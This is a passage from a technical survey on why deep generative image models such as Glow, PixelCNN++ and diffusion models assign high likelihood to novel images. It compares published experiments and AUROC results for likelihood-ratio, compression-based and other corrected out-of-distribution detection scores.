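Other groups found the problem at about the same time. According to Nalisnick and colleagues, Choi and Jang independently reported in 2018 that Glow assigns higher density to SVHN images than to CIFAR-10 images, and proposed an ensemble-based score as a remedy. Nalisnick and colleagues also mention that Hendrycks and colleagues found PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, unreliable for detecting outliers.

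Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019, first circulated in 2018) reached a similar conclusion about PixelCNN++ with a different kind of test in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*. They trained the model on one dataset, chose the threshold using novel images from a second, and took the novel images for the final test from a third. Half of the test images were familiar, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Averaged over 308 combinations, thresholding the log density had an accuracy they call surprisingly low, and in some settings it did worse than guessing. A simpler method did better on every training dataset. It trains a network to compress and rebuild images and flags those with an unusual reconstruction error.

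Accuracy can easily fall below 50% if the novel images score too high. When half the test images are familiar and half are novel, a threshold that flags 5% of the familiar images and none of the novel ones is 47.5% accurate. The low accuracy could also come partly from thresholds that suited the second dataset but not the third, which wouldn't affect AUROC. Shafaei and colleagues suspected that the model's estimates are reliable only near the training data. They also thought a perfect density estimator would solve the problem, but the theorems of 2021 contradict this unless familiar and novel inputs are disjoint.

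### Newer flows and diffusion models

Kamkari and colleagues tested a more flexible flow and a diffusion model in 2024. They chose a flow built from splines, which are smooth curves made of several pieces, because Glow had produced visible flaws in some of the images it generated. Kim and Yoon tested Glow and ResFlow on ten pairs of datasets. ResFlow is a flow made from residual networks constrained to be invertible. The table gives the AUROC of the plain log density in both studies. Omniglot is a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. A dash means the tables being compared have no entry for that pair.

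| Familiar against novel | Spline flow (Kamkari) | Diffusion (Kamkari) | ResFlow (Kim and Yoon) | Glow (Kim and Yoon) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.063 | 0.064 | 0.026 | 0.081 |
| CIFAR-100 against SVHN | – | – | 0.028 | 0.094 |
| CelebA against SVHN | – | – | 0.016 | 0.129 |
| CIFAR-10 against CelebA | 0.391 | 0.360 | 0.635 | 0.514 |
| CelebA against CIFAR-10 | – | – | 0.582 | 0.741 |
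| FashionMNIST against MNIST | 0.073 | 0.240 | 0.880 | 0.736 |
| FashionMNIST against Omniglot | 0.085 | 0.952 | – | – |
| MNIST against FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| MNIST against Omniglot | 0.796 | 1.000 | – | – |
| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.992 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-100 | – | – | 0.995 | 0.991 |
| SVHN against CelebA | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

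The original finding holds up well for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. All four models trained on CIFAR-10 rank SVHN's house numbers as more familiar than new CIFAR-10 images in more than 90% of comparisons. The diffusion model does no better than the spline flow, even though it generates images in a very different way. The asymmetry also holds, since every model trained on SVHN detects the other colour datasets almost perfectly.

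Results for FashionMNIST against MNIST are less consistent. The spline flow performs very poorly, as the 2018 Glow did, but both of Kim and Yoon's models rank most of the pairs correctly. Kim and Yoon still list this comparison among the recognised failures. The type of model can't fully explain the difference in results, because one of their models is also a Glow. They enlarged the images to 32 × 32 pixels and copied the single grey channel into three identical ones, whereas the 2018 experiment used the original format. Either step could affect the densities, as could differences in training, and we can't tell which matters by comparing separate studies.

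Whether a model trained on FashionMNIST rates Omniglot images higher depends on the type of model, even within one study. Kamkari and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.085 with the spline flow and 0.952 with the diffusion model. The images have the same entropy in both cases, so the models must differ in how well they fit them. Novel data that are simpler than the familiar data therefore don't always score higher.

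Kamkari and colleagues also scored images that the models had generated themselves. These usually received lower densities than real images from the training source, and often lower than novel images too. This happened even with models trained on MNIST, which earlier work had considered unproblematic. A perfect model would give its own samples the same distribution of densities as new images from the training source, so the gap is direct evidence that these models don't fit their data exactly. It doesn't prove that the misfit raises the densities of novel images. The pattern also doesn't appear in every model. The Glow model that Zhang and colleagues used gave its own samples higher densities than celebrity faces 96% of the time.

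### What a pair of datasets can show

Models trained on CIFAR-10 assign higher densities to SVHN images than to CIFAR-10 images, and several groups have reproduced this failure with different models. This one failure is enough to refute the claim that a low density is a reliable sign of novelty in general. Success on one source of novel inputs is much weaker evidence for the claim, because the detector may do badly on another.

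Shafaei and colleagues measured how much a detector's accuracy on one kind of novel image can overstate its accuracy on others. They trained an ordinary classifier to tell one dataset from another, using the second as its examples of novelty. It was almost perfect on new images from those two datasets, but its average accuracy fell to 68% when the novel images came from a third. The classifier had learned only how the first two datasets differed, so it could not reliably tell whether an image belonged to the first.

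A density model never sees novel images in training, but a researcher can still overfit to them by choosing the score after seeing the results. Kamkari's spline flow has an AUROC of 0.063 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, so flagging the highest densities instead of the lowest would raise it to 0.937. The same reversal would lower the AUROC for SVHN against CIFAR-10 from 0.987 to 0.013. Someone who tested only the first pair might conclude that the reversed rule was a good detector.

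The choice of pairs also affects any overall figure. ResFlow's AUROC averages 0.32 over the five pairs that Kim and Yoon describe as known failures and 0.91 over the other five. Neither average shows how well the model would detect novel images in general, because nobody drew the pairs at random from the situations a detector might face. Kamkari and colleagues note that papers often leave out the pairs on which plain density already works, since they seem too easy. Without those pairs, readers can't tell whether a proposed remedy harms detection where it was already good.

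Kim and Yoon's ten pairs are not independent tests, because they come from only six datasets and six of the pairs include SVHN. On these ten pairs, the plain log density has an AUROC below 0.5 only when SVHN is the novel dataset. This is strong evidence that density models of photographs have trouble with SVHN's house numbers, but weaker evidence about how common the problem is among other kinds of novel image.

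Images from different datasets can also show the same things. ImageNet and CIFAR-10 both contain photographs of dogs, so an ImageNet model that accepts a CIFAR-10 dog fails the test, even though accepting it may be correct. Shafaei and colleagues recommend choosing datasets that have no labels in common. Such datasets can still differ in contrast, cropping and resizing, any of which could affect the density. A detector might separate two datasets perfectly because one is blurrier, or fail for the same reason, and the AUROC would not show which difference had affected the result.

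## Experiments on why the models do this

Several groups changed part of a model or its training and measured how the scores changed, to find out why novel images, such as photos of house numbers, get high densities. The results suggest that the networks learn relationships between neighbouring pixels that hold in almost any picture, and that maximum-likelihood training does little to correct this.

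### How a flow predicts pixels from their neighbours

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked inside RealNVP, which scales and shifts half of the values at each layer, as Glow does. If the network in one of these coupling layers computes a shift m and a log scale factor s for a value x, the output is

z = (x − m) · e^s.

A large s increases the volume term, but it also magnifies z, which lowers the latent density. A large s therefore raises the total density only if m is close to x, so the network learns to predict one half of the image from the other. In a single layer whose outputs should be standard normal, the best scale factor is 1 divided by the typical prediction error. Halving the error then adds one bit per predicted value to the log density. If the same held for a whole flow, the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension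 between house numbers and photographs would mean that prediction errors are about half as large on house numbers.

A pattern called a mask determines which half stays unchanged. RealNVP often uses a checkerboard mask, so the network can predict each pixel from its neighbours. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small flow of this kind on FashionMNIST and found that it also predicted the pixels of MNIST digits well. The scale factors were largest in plain backgrounds and patches of a single colour, where a pixel usually matches its neighbours.

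This could explain why faint noise lowered the density of house-number images so sharply in Kim and Yoon's experiment, because the noise in one pixel is unpredictable from the pixels around it. It also fits the constant-volume flow, which cannot adjust its scale factors, so accurate predictions raise the latent density instead by keeping z small.

A flow's latent output has as many values as the image, so one can display it as a picture. Kirichenko and colleagues did this for a digit scored by the FashionMNIST model. The output looked noisy, but the digit's edges were still recognisable, and averaging over 40 draws of the random noise added to the pixels made them clearer. In another test, they replaced the latent values for a 10 × 10 square in the middle of an image with random ones and ran the flow backwards. A model trained on CelebA put a face in the square and reproduced the rest of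 the picture almost perfectly, even when the picture was a house number, which showed that its way of encoding pictures worked on almost anything.

### Restricting what the layers can use

If neighbouring pixels cause the problem, hiding them should help. Kirichenko and colleagues tried masks that divide the image into a top half and a bottom half. In a three-layer flow trained on FashionMNIST, the first layer predicted the bottom half poorly, but the next two reproduced their halves almost perfectly, even when the images were of digits. The first layer had encoded information about the top half in its changes to the bottom half, and the second layer decoded it. Without that information, a network trained only on clothing couldn't infer the top of a digit from the bottom.

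They designed another sequence of masks to make this harder. It divides the image into quarters, and information about a quarter must pass through several layers before it can help to update that quarter again. They then compared the three kinds of mask in flows of the same size:

| Mask | FashionMNIST against MNIST | CelebA against SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | Digits score higher | House numbers score higher |
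| Top and bottom halves | Digits still score higher on average, by less | House numbers still score higher on average, by less |
| Cycle of quarters | Clothing scores higher on average | House numbers score slightly higher |

They also kept the ordinary masks but made each layer's network pass its information through a bottleneck of l numbers. With l set to 50 or 10, the FashionMNIST model gave clothing much higher densities than digits. Narrowing the bottleneck lowered the densities of digits but left those of clothing unchanged. For the CelebA model, the bottleneck reduced the gap, but house numbers still got slightly higher densities than faces.

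These experiments are good evidence that the architecture affects the ranking, because the training data and objective stayed the same. They also show that either local prediction is hard to remove or it isn't the only cause. Zhang and colleagues cite a similar result from Schirrmeister and colleagues. Glow's convolutional layers process small neighbourhoods of pixels, and replacing them with fully connected layers improved detection on the difficult pairs of datasets but made the model fit its data less well.

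Kirichenko and colleagues made a more drastic change by fitting RealNVP to image features instead of pixels. They used EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, to compute 1,792 features for each image. The table compares the AUROC of the log density on pixels and on features.

| Familiar against novel | Pixels | Classifier features |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.060 | 0.733 |
| CIFAR-10 against CelebA | 0.560 | 1.000 |
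| CelebA against SVHN | 0.063 | 1.000 |
| CelebA against CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 1.000 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | 0.984 | 1.000 |
| SVHN against CelebA | 0.990 | 1.000 |

Dimension alone can't explain the improvement, because the features still have more than half as many dimensions as the pixels. But this test changed several things at once. EfficientNet had learned from labelled photographs which differences between images matter, and the flow fitted to its features used fully connected networks instead of convolutional ones. The result shows that a density threshold can work on suitable features, but not which change was responsible. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) similarly found that a diffusion model's likelihood performed on par with leading detectors when they fitted the model to features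 from pretrained networks.

### Errors that held-out likelihood barely registers

Researchers usually judge a density model by its samples and its average log-likelihood on held-out familiar data, and neither would reveal a small amount of probability misplaced on novel inputs. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, there are a million equally likely familiar images, and a perfect model gives them an average log probability of −13.8155. A second model moves one ten-thousandth of the total probability onto 100 novel images. Each novel image then has a probability of one in a million, slightly more than each familiar image. Yet the average log probability of familiar images falls only to −13.8156, and on average only one sample in 10,000 is novel.

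With 10,000 novel images instead of 100, the model would have to move 1% of the probability, and the average would fall to −13.8255. The error is therefore hardest to notice when the novel images occupy a small part of the space. Zhang and colleagues think this is plausible for house numbers and digits, because far more combinations of pixels make a textured picture than a smooth one, but nobody has measured these volumes.

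Their experiment with PixelCNN++ shows that a real network can have almost the same held-out likelihood with either ranking. They trained five copies on FashionMNIST by maximum likelihood, and five more with an objective that also pushed down the likelihood of MNIST digits:

| Training | Average log-likelihood of new FashionMNIST images | AUROC against MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | −1,550 | 0.097 |
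| Maximum likelihood, with digits pushed down | −1,562 | 1.000 |

The ranking reversed completely while the held-out likelihood changed by less than 1%. Different random starting points alone produced a standard deviation of 6 or 7. The model that fails had the slightly higher held-out likelihood, so selecting models by this measure would keep the worse detector. The partly trained Glow that beat the true density at detecting celebrity faces showed the same mismatch between fit and detection on a larger scale.

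Kirichenko and colleagues prove a related result about the training data. For any bounded density and any finite set of novel images, another density has the same values on every training image but arbitrarily high values on the novel ones. The proof keeps the original density inside tiny balls around the training images and moves all the remaining probability to the novel images. The training likelihood therefore can't determine how a model ranks novel images. But the altered density would be zero on almost every new image of the familiar kind, so testing on held-out data would reveal the problem, whereas it would not reveal the error in Zhang's example.

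A learned density can have large errors that go unnoticed. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (Song, Song and Ermon, 2019) considers data in two narrow clusters at −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single normal distribution fitted to these data by maximum likelihood is centred on 0, with a standard deviation of about 1. Its density is therefore highest at 0, where familiar data almost never fall. Its average log-likelihood is about 1.6 nats per input below the best possible value, but one can see this only if that value is known. For images it is not known, because it depends on the unknown entropy of the data.

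### Pushing down the density of example outliers

Maximum likelihood never directly penalises density away from the training images. Training with example outliers adds the missing penalty.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, did this by adding a second term to the training loss. For density models, it compares the log density of a familiar image x with that of an outlier y. *An Outlier Exposure Approach to Improve Visual Anomaly Detection Performance* (2022), which applies the method to a RealNVP model for mobile robots, writes the penalty as

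max(0, γ + log p(y) − log p(x)).

The penalty is zero once the outlier's log density is at least γ below the familiar image's. Otherwise, training pushes the two apart.

Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, using outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a varied collection of small pictures from the web. They first removed any pictures that appear in the CIFAR datasets. After two passes, the AUROC against SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, had risen from 0.158 to 0.758. The model still ranked the house number as more familiar than the CIFAR-10 image in about a quarter of comparisons.

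The variety of outliers used in training seems to matter. Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP, a flow, to maximise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and minimise that of one other dataset. The model separated the two datasets clearly, so a flow has the capacity to tell them apart. But when the outliers were CelebA (faces), the model still gave SVHN (house numbers) about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10, and when the outliers were SVHN, it did the same for CelebA. Hendrycks and colleagues found a similar problem when they used noisy versions of images as outliers for a classifier. It memorised the noise pattern and was no better at detecting new kinds of outlier.

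These results support the idea that the models fail partly because a training signal is missing. They don't show that the original density was wrong, because the penalty would lower the model's density on the outliers even if the true density there were high. With enough weight on the penalty, the model acts less like a density estimate and more like a classifier that separates familiar images from outliers, much like the method of Steinwart and colleagues.

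### Separating classes in latent space

*Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2019) examined the distribution of latent codes. Flows and VAEs usually start from a normal distribution, which has one peak, but FashionMNIST contains separate kinds of clothing. A smooth map that turns one connected region into several clusters has to leave regions that connect them, and novel images might fall in those regions.

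They first tested this in two dimensions, with familiar points in two clusters and novel points halfway between. With a single-peaked latent distribution, a flow gave the familiar points an average log density of −3.25 and the novel points −4.87. With two peaks, the average for the novel points fell to −40.11.

They then trained Glow on just the trousers and sneakers in FashionMNIST. In the two-peaked version, they assigned trousers to one peak and sneakers to the other, and placed the peaks 100 standard deviations apart along one latent coordinate. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood of MNIST digits, where a higher number means lower density.

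| Training images | Latent distribution | Digits under Glow |
|---|---|---|
| Trousers and sneakers | One peak | 1,372 |
| Trousers only | One peak | 1,792 |
| Sneakers only | One peak | 1,595 |
| Trousers and sneakers | Two peaks | 2,680 |

Bridges can't be the main explanation. A model trained only on trousers has no second class to form a bridge to, yet the densities it gave digits were much closer to the original model's than to the two-peaked model's. A VAE showed the same pattern.

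The distance between the peaks may explain most of the effect. A digit halfway between them is 50 standard deviations from each, which would account for 50²/2 = 1,250 nats of the 1,308-nat increase. Since Kamoi and Kobayashi assigned the images to peaks by class, the model may have learned a coordinate that separates trousers from sneakers, and digits are neither. If so, the improvement comes from the labels as much as from the shape of the latent distribution.

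The method also worked less well on more varied data. Even when Kamoi and Kobayashi reduced CIFAR-10 to one cluster of similar images from each of two classes, separating the peaks had only a limited effect on the densities Glow assigned to images of house numbers.

### Disagreement between models

If training leaves the density of novel images largely undetermined, models trained on the same data should assign those images different densities. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato, 2019) bases a novelty score on this idea. It randomly samples many plausible sets of weights for a VAE instead of using only the best-fitting set. Averaging the resulting models' likelihoods doesn't help, so the score measures how unevenly the likelihoods are distributed across the models.

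Let w₁, …, w_M be the likelihoods that M models give to one input, rescaled to add up to 1. The score is

D = 1/(w₁² + … + w_M²).

If all the models agree, D equals M. If one model's likelihood is far above the rest, D is close to 1, and a threshold flags the input as novel. The score is very sensitive to differences in log-likelihood. With two models, a difference of 1 nat gives D = 1.65 and a difference of 10 nats gives about 1.0001.

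They tested a version that samples only the decoder's weights and another that samples the encoder's too. The table gives the AUROC.

| Familiar against novel | Plain log-likelihood | Decoder sampled | Both sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST against MNIST | 0.557 | 0.904 | 0.921 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | 0.574 | 0.807 | 0.814 |
| Eight FashionMNIST classes against the other two | 0.565 | 0.693 | 0.683 |

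The improvement on MNIST fits the idea of a missing training signal, but Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato's baseline is unusual. Their plain VAE scored only 0.574 on SVHN against CIFAR-10, a pair on which flows score above 0.98. It did better in the opposite direction, contrary to the results of Nalisnick and colleagues. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether disagreement would detect SVHN images for a model that clearly assigns them too high a density.

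It might, because models that all overrate a house number by about 3,300 bits could still differ from one another by 50 bits, and D would reflect that difference.

### What batch statistics reveal

Batch normalization is a common layer that subtracts an average from its inputs and divides the result by a standard deviation. During training, it calculates both from the current batch of images. When scoring new images, it normally uses fixed values accumulated from the training set. Song and colleagues trained models in the usual way, then scored images once with the batch's own values and once with the fixed ones. The table gives RealNVP's results in bits per dimension.

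| Training data | Images scored | Fixed statistics | Batch's own statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.92 | 2.94 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.74 | 9.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.48 | 3.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.44 | 11.10 |

The two modes use the same weights but give opposite rankings. A batch of house numbers and a batch of photographs must therefore produce quite different averages inside the network, even though the ordinary density doesn't show this. Kirichenko and colleagues could also see a difference in the latent images. When the model used the batch's own statistics, the shape of a digit stood out, while clothing like that in the training data left no visible structure.

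Song and colleagues built a detector that compares an image's score when test images make up 10% of the batch with its score when they make up 90%. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 1.00 for RealNVP and 0.99 for PixelCNN++, compared with 0.07 and 0.10 for the plain log density. But the detector relies on other test images from the same source. This is easier than judging a single image, because a batch contains more information about its source. Kirichenko and colleagues object that in most applications, inputs don't arrive in batches that are either all familiar or all novel.

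### How the explanations fit together

These experiments support three compatible explanations. The architecture makes local texture easy to predict in almost any image, maximum likelihood training provides no direct signal to lower the density of unfamiliar images, and the resulting error barely affects held-out likelihood. The architecture could also explain why so many models assign too much density to smooth images, which the other two explanations do not.

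Coupling layers can't be the whole cause, because models without them also fail. Work on newer models suggests a more general version of the explanation. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) adds noise to images and uses a diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet to remove it. The model often reconstructs pictures of textures accurately, although it never trained on them. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) finds that rectified flows, which move noise to data along nearly straight paths, also assign higher likelihood to simple images.

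Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) ran the most direct recent test in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*. They ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by density under several models and found smoother images near the top each time. They then retrained some of the models on only the 10% of training images with the lowest density, and finally on only the lowest-density image. The ranking barely changed, though it should have if simple images score highly because the training set contains many of them. The table gives the rank correlation with the original model's ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Lu and colleagues checked each restricted model at two points in training.

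| Model | Trained on the lowest 10% | Trained on one image |
|---|---|---|
| Glow | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.89 and 0.84 |
| iGPT, an autoregressive image model | 0.80 and 0.94 | 0.96 and 0.94 |

The single-image result fits the local-texture explanation well. One photograph contains a thousand pixels, each with neighbours, which may be enough to learn that adjacent pixels tend to match, but it contains almost no information about which kinds of object belong in CIFAR-10.

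The experiment with a single training image also provides evidence about whether the high densities are errors. When the training data consist of one image, no other image has any probability under the data distribution, so the model's ranking of the others must come from the network and its training. A model trained on all of CIFAR-10 produces much the same ranking, which suggests that most of its ranking also comes from the network and its training. That ranking could still be correct, because the true density of photographs might also be higher for simple ones.

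Lu and colleagues also built density-like scores for networks that learn image features without modelling a density. One of these networks, DINOv2, is an exception to the pattern, because its scores had almost no correlation with those from the diffusion model, PixelCNN++ or iGPT. The researchers attribute this to CIFAR-10's low resolution, since DINOv2 learned from much larger images, but they would need to run the comparison on larger images to confirm this explanation.

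## Scores that correct the density for how simple an input is

Density models trained on photographs assign high density to smooth, simple images regardless of what they show. Several groups have tried to correct for this by subtracting the part of the score that comes from simplicity, so that the remainder reflects how well the image matches the training data in particular. On the dataset pairs where plain density is known to fail, this often raises the AUROC from below 0.1 to above 0.9. But each correction relies on an assumption about novel inputs, and some do worse than plain density when that assumption is wrong.

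### Comparing two densities

Most of these scores have the form

score(x) = log p(x) − log r(x),

where p is the model of the familiar data and r is the reference density. The detector flags inputs with a low score. A constant r leaves plain density's ranking unchanged. If r is the true density of novel inputs, the score is optimal by the Neyman–Pearson lemma and doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. Nobody knows the true r, so each method puts something else in its place.

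Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem explain why this can help when novel inputs are simple. If novel inputs have density q, their average score is

E_q[log p(x) − log r(x)] = KL(q ‖ r) − KL(q ‖ p).

This cancels the entropy of q, which gives tightly clustered data their advantage. The cancellation helps only if r fits the novel inputs at least about as well as it fits the familiar ones. A uniform r fails this condition for simple data because, over a region of volume V, KL(q ‖ r) = log V − H(q). This is large when q has low entropy, so the advantage returns.

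A rough guess at the reference distribution can be enough. In the earlier example with 3,072 dimensions, familiar data have a standard deviation of 1 and novel data 0.5, and plain density ranks nearly all the novel data as more familiar. Suppose the reference is a normal distribution with the same centre and a standard deviation of 0.7. The score is then a constant plus about 0.52 times the squared distance from the centre, so a threshold flags inputs near the centre, including virtually all the novel data. But it misses novel data with a standard deviation of 2, which plain density would easily catch.

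### A background model trained on altered inputs

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) noticed in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that background pixels dominate the likelihood. They trained a PixelCNN++ on FashionMNIST and found a correlation of 0.85 between an image's log-likelihood and its share of black pixels. They therefore treated an input as background plus meaningful content and assumed that the two are independent, so that the likelihood is the product of a factor for each.

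To cancel the background factor, they train a second model on damaged copies of the training data. Each value in a copy has a probability μ, the mutation rate, of being swapped for a random one. The right amount of damage destroys the shape of a shirt but preserves general statistics, such as how much of the picture is black. The second model has the same architecture as the first, and an optional penalty on large weights also discourages it from learning fine detail. For an autoregressive model, the score is a sum over the values in the input:

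log p(x) − log p₀(x) = Σ [log p(x_d | earlier values) − log p₀(x_d | earlier values)],

where p₀ is the background model. A pixel that both models predict equally well contributes nothing. What remains comes from pixels that the first model predicts better or worse than the second. The table gives average AUROCs over ten training runs.

| Familiar against novel | Plain log-likelihood | Ratio | Ratio with weight penalty |
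|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST against MNIST | 0.089 | 0.973 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.095 | 0.931 | 0.930 |
| Known bacteria against later discoveries | 0.626 | 0.732 | 0.755 |

The ratio varied more between runs than the plain likelihood did. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, its standard error was 0.032, compared with 0.003. The FashionMNIST images with the lowest ratios were unusual items such as striped dresses and sandals with high ropes, so these would be the first images that a threshold on the ratio wrongly flagged.

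### Bacteria discovered after the training data

The last row of the table comes from a benchmark that Ren and colleagues modeled on a practical problem. Doctors can diagnose some infections by identifying bacteria from fragments of DNA. A classifier can name only the kinds of bacteria in its training data, but an estimated 60% to 80% of genomic sequences belong to bacteria that are still unknown.

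They used dates of discovery to decide what counts as novel. The familiar data come from ten genera known before 2011, including *Salmonella* and *Staphylococcus*. Sixty genera discovered from 2011 to 2015 serve as novel examples for choosing settings, and another 60, discovered from 2016 onwards, as the novel inputs in the final test. The familiar sequences in that test come from the same ten genera, but from genomes released from 2016 onwards, so that the training and test genomes don't overlap. Every sequence is a fragment 250 letters long, a common length for sequencing machines.

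The density model was an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one letter at a time. It predicted the next of the four letters correctly 45% of the time. Its likelihood depended heavily on the share of letters that were G or C, much as an image's likelihood depends on its black pixels. This share ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria, but the ratio was roughly independent of it. The ratio's AUROC was 0.755, compared with 0.697 for the best classifier-based method tested.

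An AUROC of 0.755 still leaves many mistakes, and this average covers large differences between genera. The ratio had an AUROC of 0.904 on *Moorea* but only 0.535 on *Lelliottia*, which is genetically much closer to the familiar bacteria. Averaging the predictions of 20 classifiers gave an AUROC of 0.866 on *Lelliottia*. Across all 60 genera, the ratio's AUROC had a correlation of 0.57 with genetic distance from the nearest familiar genus.

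### Subtracting the size of a compressed file

A general-purpose compressor can supply the reference without any training. Lossless formats such as PNG store simpler images in smaller files. In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) compared file size with likelihood across 12 image collections. The correlation was between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10, depending on the model and compressor, and about −0.77 for models trained on FashionMNIST.

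They also varied complexity directly by averaging the pixels of random noise in ever larger blocks until the whole image was one colour. The log-likelihood rose at each step. File size alone was about as bad a detector as the model. Flagging the largest files gave an AUROC of 0.077 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and flagging the lowest densities under Glow gave 0.083.

If a compressor stores x in L(x) bits, one can treat it as a model that gives x the probability 2^(−L(x)). Substituting this for the reference, and reversing the sign so that a high score means novel, gives

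S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x),

with both terms in bits per dimension. S is the number of bits by which the model does worse than the compressor. In the following example, all the numbers are invented:

| Image | Bits under the model | Bits in the compressed file | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar photograph | 3.4 | 4.6 | −1.2 |
| House number | 2.4 | 2.9 | −0.5 |
| Plain grey square | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

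Plain density ranks the photograph as the most novel of the three, because the model needs the most bits for it. S ranks it as the least novel, because the model has learned enough about photographs to encode it in 1.2 fewer bits than the compressor. The model saves only 0.5 bits on the house number, and it needs more bits than the compressor for the grey square. Serrà and colleagues mention zero as a natural threshold, which amounts to choosing whichever model explains the input better. In this example, a threshold of zero would miss the house number, while a threshold of −0.8 would catch both novel images.

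The table gives the AUROCs they obtained with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 and FLIF, a modern compressor.

| Images compared with CIFAR-10 training images | Plain log density | S |
|---|---|---|
| One constant colour | 0.024 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.863 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| New CIFAR-10 images | 0.564 | 0.618 |

The last row shows a flaw in the test. New CIFAR-10 images are not novel, so their AUROC should be 0.5. It was 0.618 because the familiar scores came from the model's training images, which have somewhat higher densities than new ones. This makes the results look better than they would in use, especially on CIFAR-100, where the AUROC is only 0.118 higher than for new CIFAR-10 images.

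The score is described as parameter-free, but someone must choose the compressor. For Glow on FashionMNIST against MNIST, the AUROC was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, JPEG2000 gave the highest AUROC, 0.974, and PNG the lowest, 0.787.

### A general image model as the reference

Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, corrected the density score by subtracting the score from a model of images in general. They trained Glow models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and 80 Million Tiny Images, and every pair of models ranked images almost identically, with rank correlations above 0.96. Most of the likelihood therefore reflects what all images have in common, and the subtraction should isolate what is specific to familiar images.

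In another experiment, they found that the common part has little to do with what a picture depicts. They broke images into wave patterns, each with a strength and a position, and combined the strengths from one image with the positions from another. The result looks more like the image that supplied the positions, but its likelihood had a correlation above 0.8 with the likelihoods of images sharing its strengths and below 0.05 with those of images sharing its positions.

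Their score is log p_in(x) − log p_g(x), where p_g is a general model trained on 80 Million Tiny Images and p_in is a copy of it fine-tuned on the familiar images. They compared this score with plain density and with a version of Serrà's score that used PNG, this time on held-out images.

| Familiar against novel | Plain log density | PNG as reference | General Glow as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
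| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.088 | 0.754 | 0.939 |
| CIFAR-10 against LSUN | 0.693 | 0.836 | 0.892 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.573 | 0.668 |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 0.492 | 0.441 | 0.528 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | 0.983 | 0.744 | 1.000 |
| Average of all nine pairs | 0.613 | 0.730 | 0.857 |

The PNG correction made detection worse for models trained on SVHN and tested against CIFAR-10, where plain density was already nearly perfect. Neither Ren nor Serrà had trained a model on SVHN, and Schirrmeister and colleagues criticise both for leaving out cases where plain density works well.

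On average, the ratio worked best when both models had the same architecture. It failed badly with a PixelCNN++ as the general model and a Glow as the familiar one, and the AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN fell from 0.939 to 0.166. PixelCNN++ predicts CIFAR images better than Glow does, but its lead is smaller on SVHN, so the subtraction penalised the familiar CIFAR images more than the novel SVHN ones. The reverse combination, a general Glow with a familiar PixelCNN++, had an AUROC of 0.948 on the same pair.

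A reference model works better when its training data is closer to the novel inputs. In a test on brain scans, one type of scan was familiar and three others were novel. Plain density had an AUROC of 0.533, and using the general image model as the reference raised this to 0.683. A reference model trained on all four types of scan raised it to 0.783, but its training data included the kinds of scan that the detector was meant to flag.

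General images can also serve as example outliers during training. When Schirrmeister and colleagues added a penalty that pushed p_in below p_g on these images, plain density scored 0.955 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.849 against CIFAR-100. The ratio scored 0.986 and 0.845, so the second model no longer helped much.

When no suitable general dataset is available, they suggest using only part of Glow's density. Their version of Glow outputs its latent values at three successive scales. The first two mostly describe fine texture and dominate the total, while the last describes overall shapes. The last scale's share of the log density had an AUROC of 0.929 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, almost as good as the ratio, and 0.600 against CIFAR-100.

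### Adding noise to images that look unfamiliar

Kim and Yoon change the image instead of subtracting a reference. In their experiment with house numbers, faint noise was enough to reverse the ranking, but they knew which images were novel and added noise only to those. A real detector doesn't have this information, so their 2026 method, Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation, sets the amount of noise by each image's similarity to the training images.

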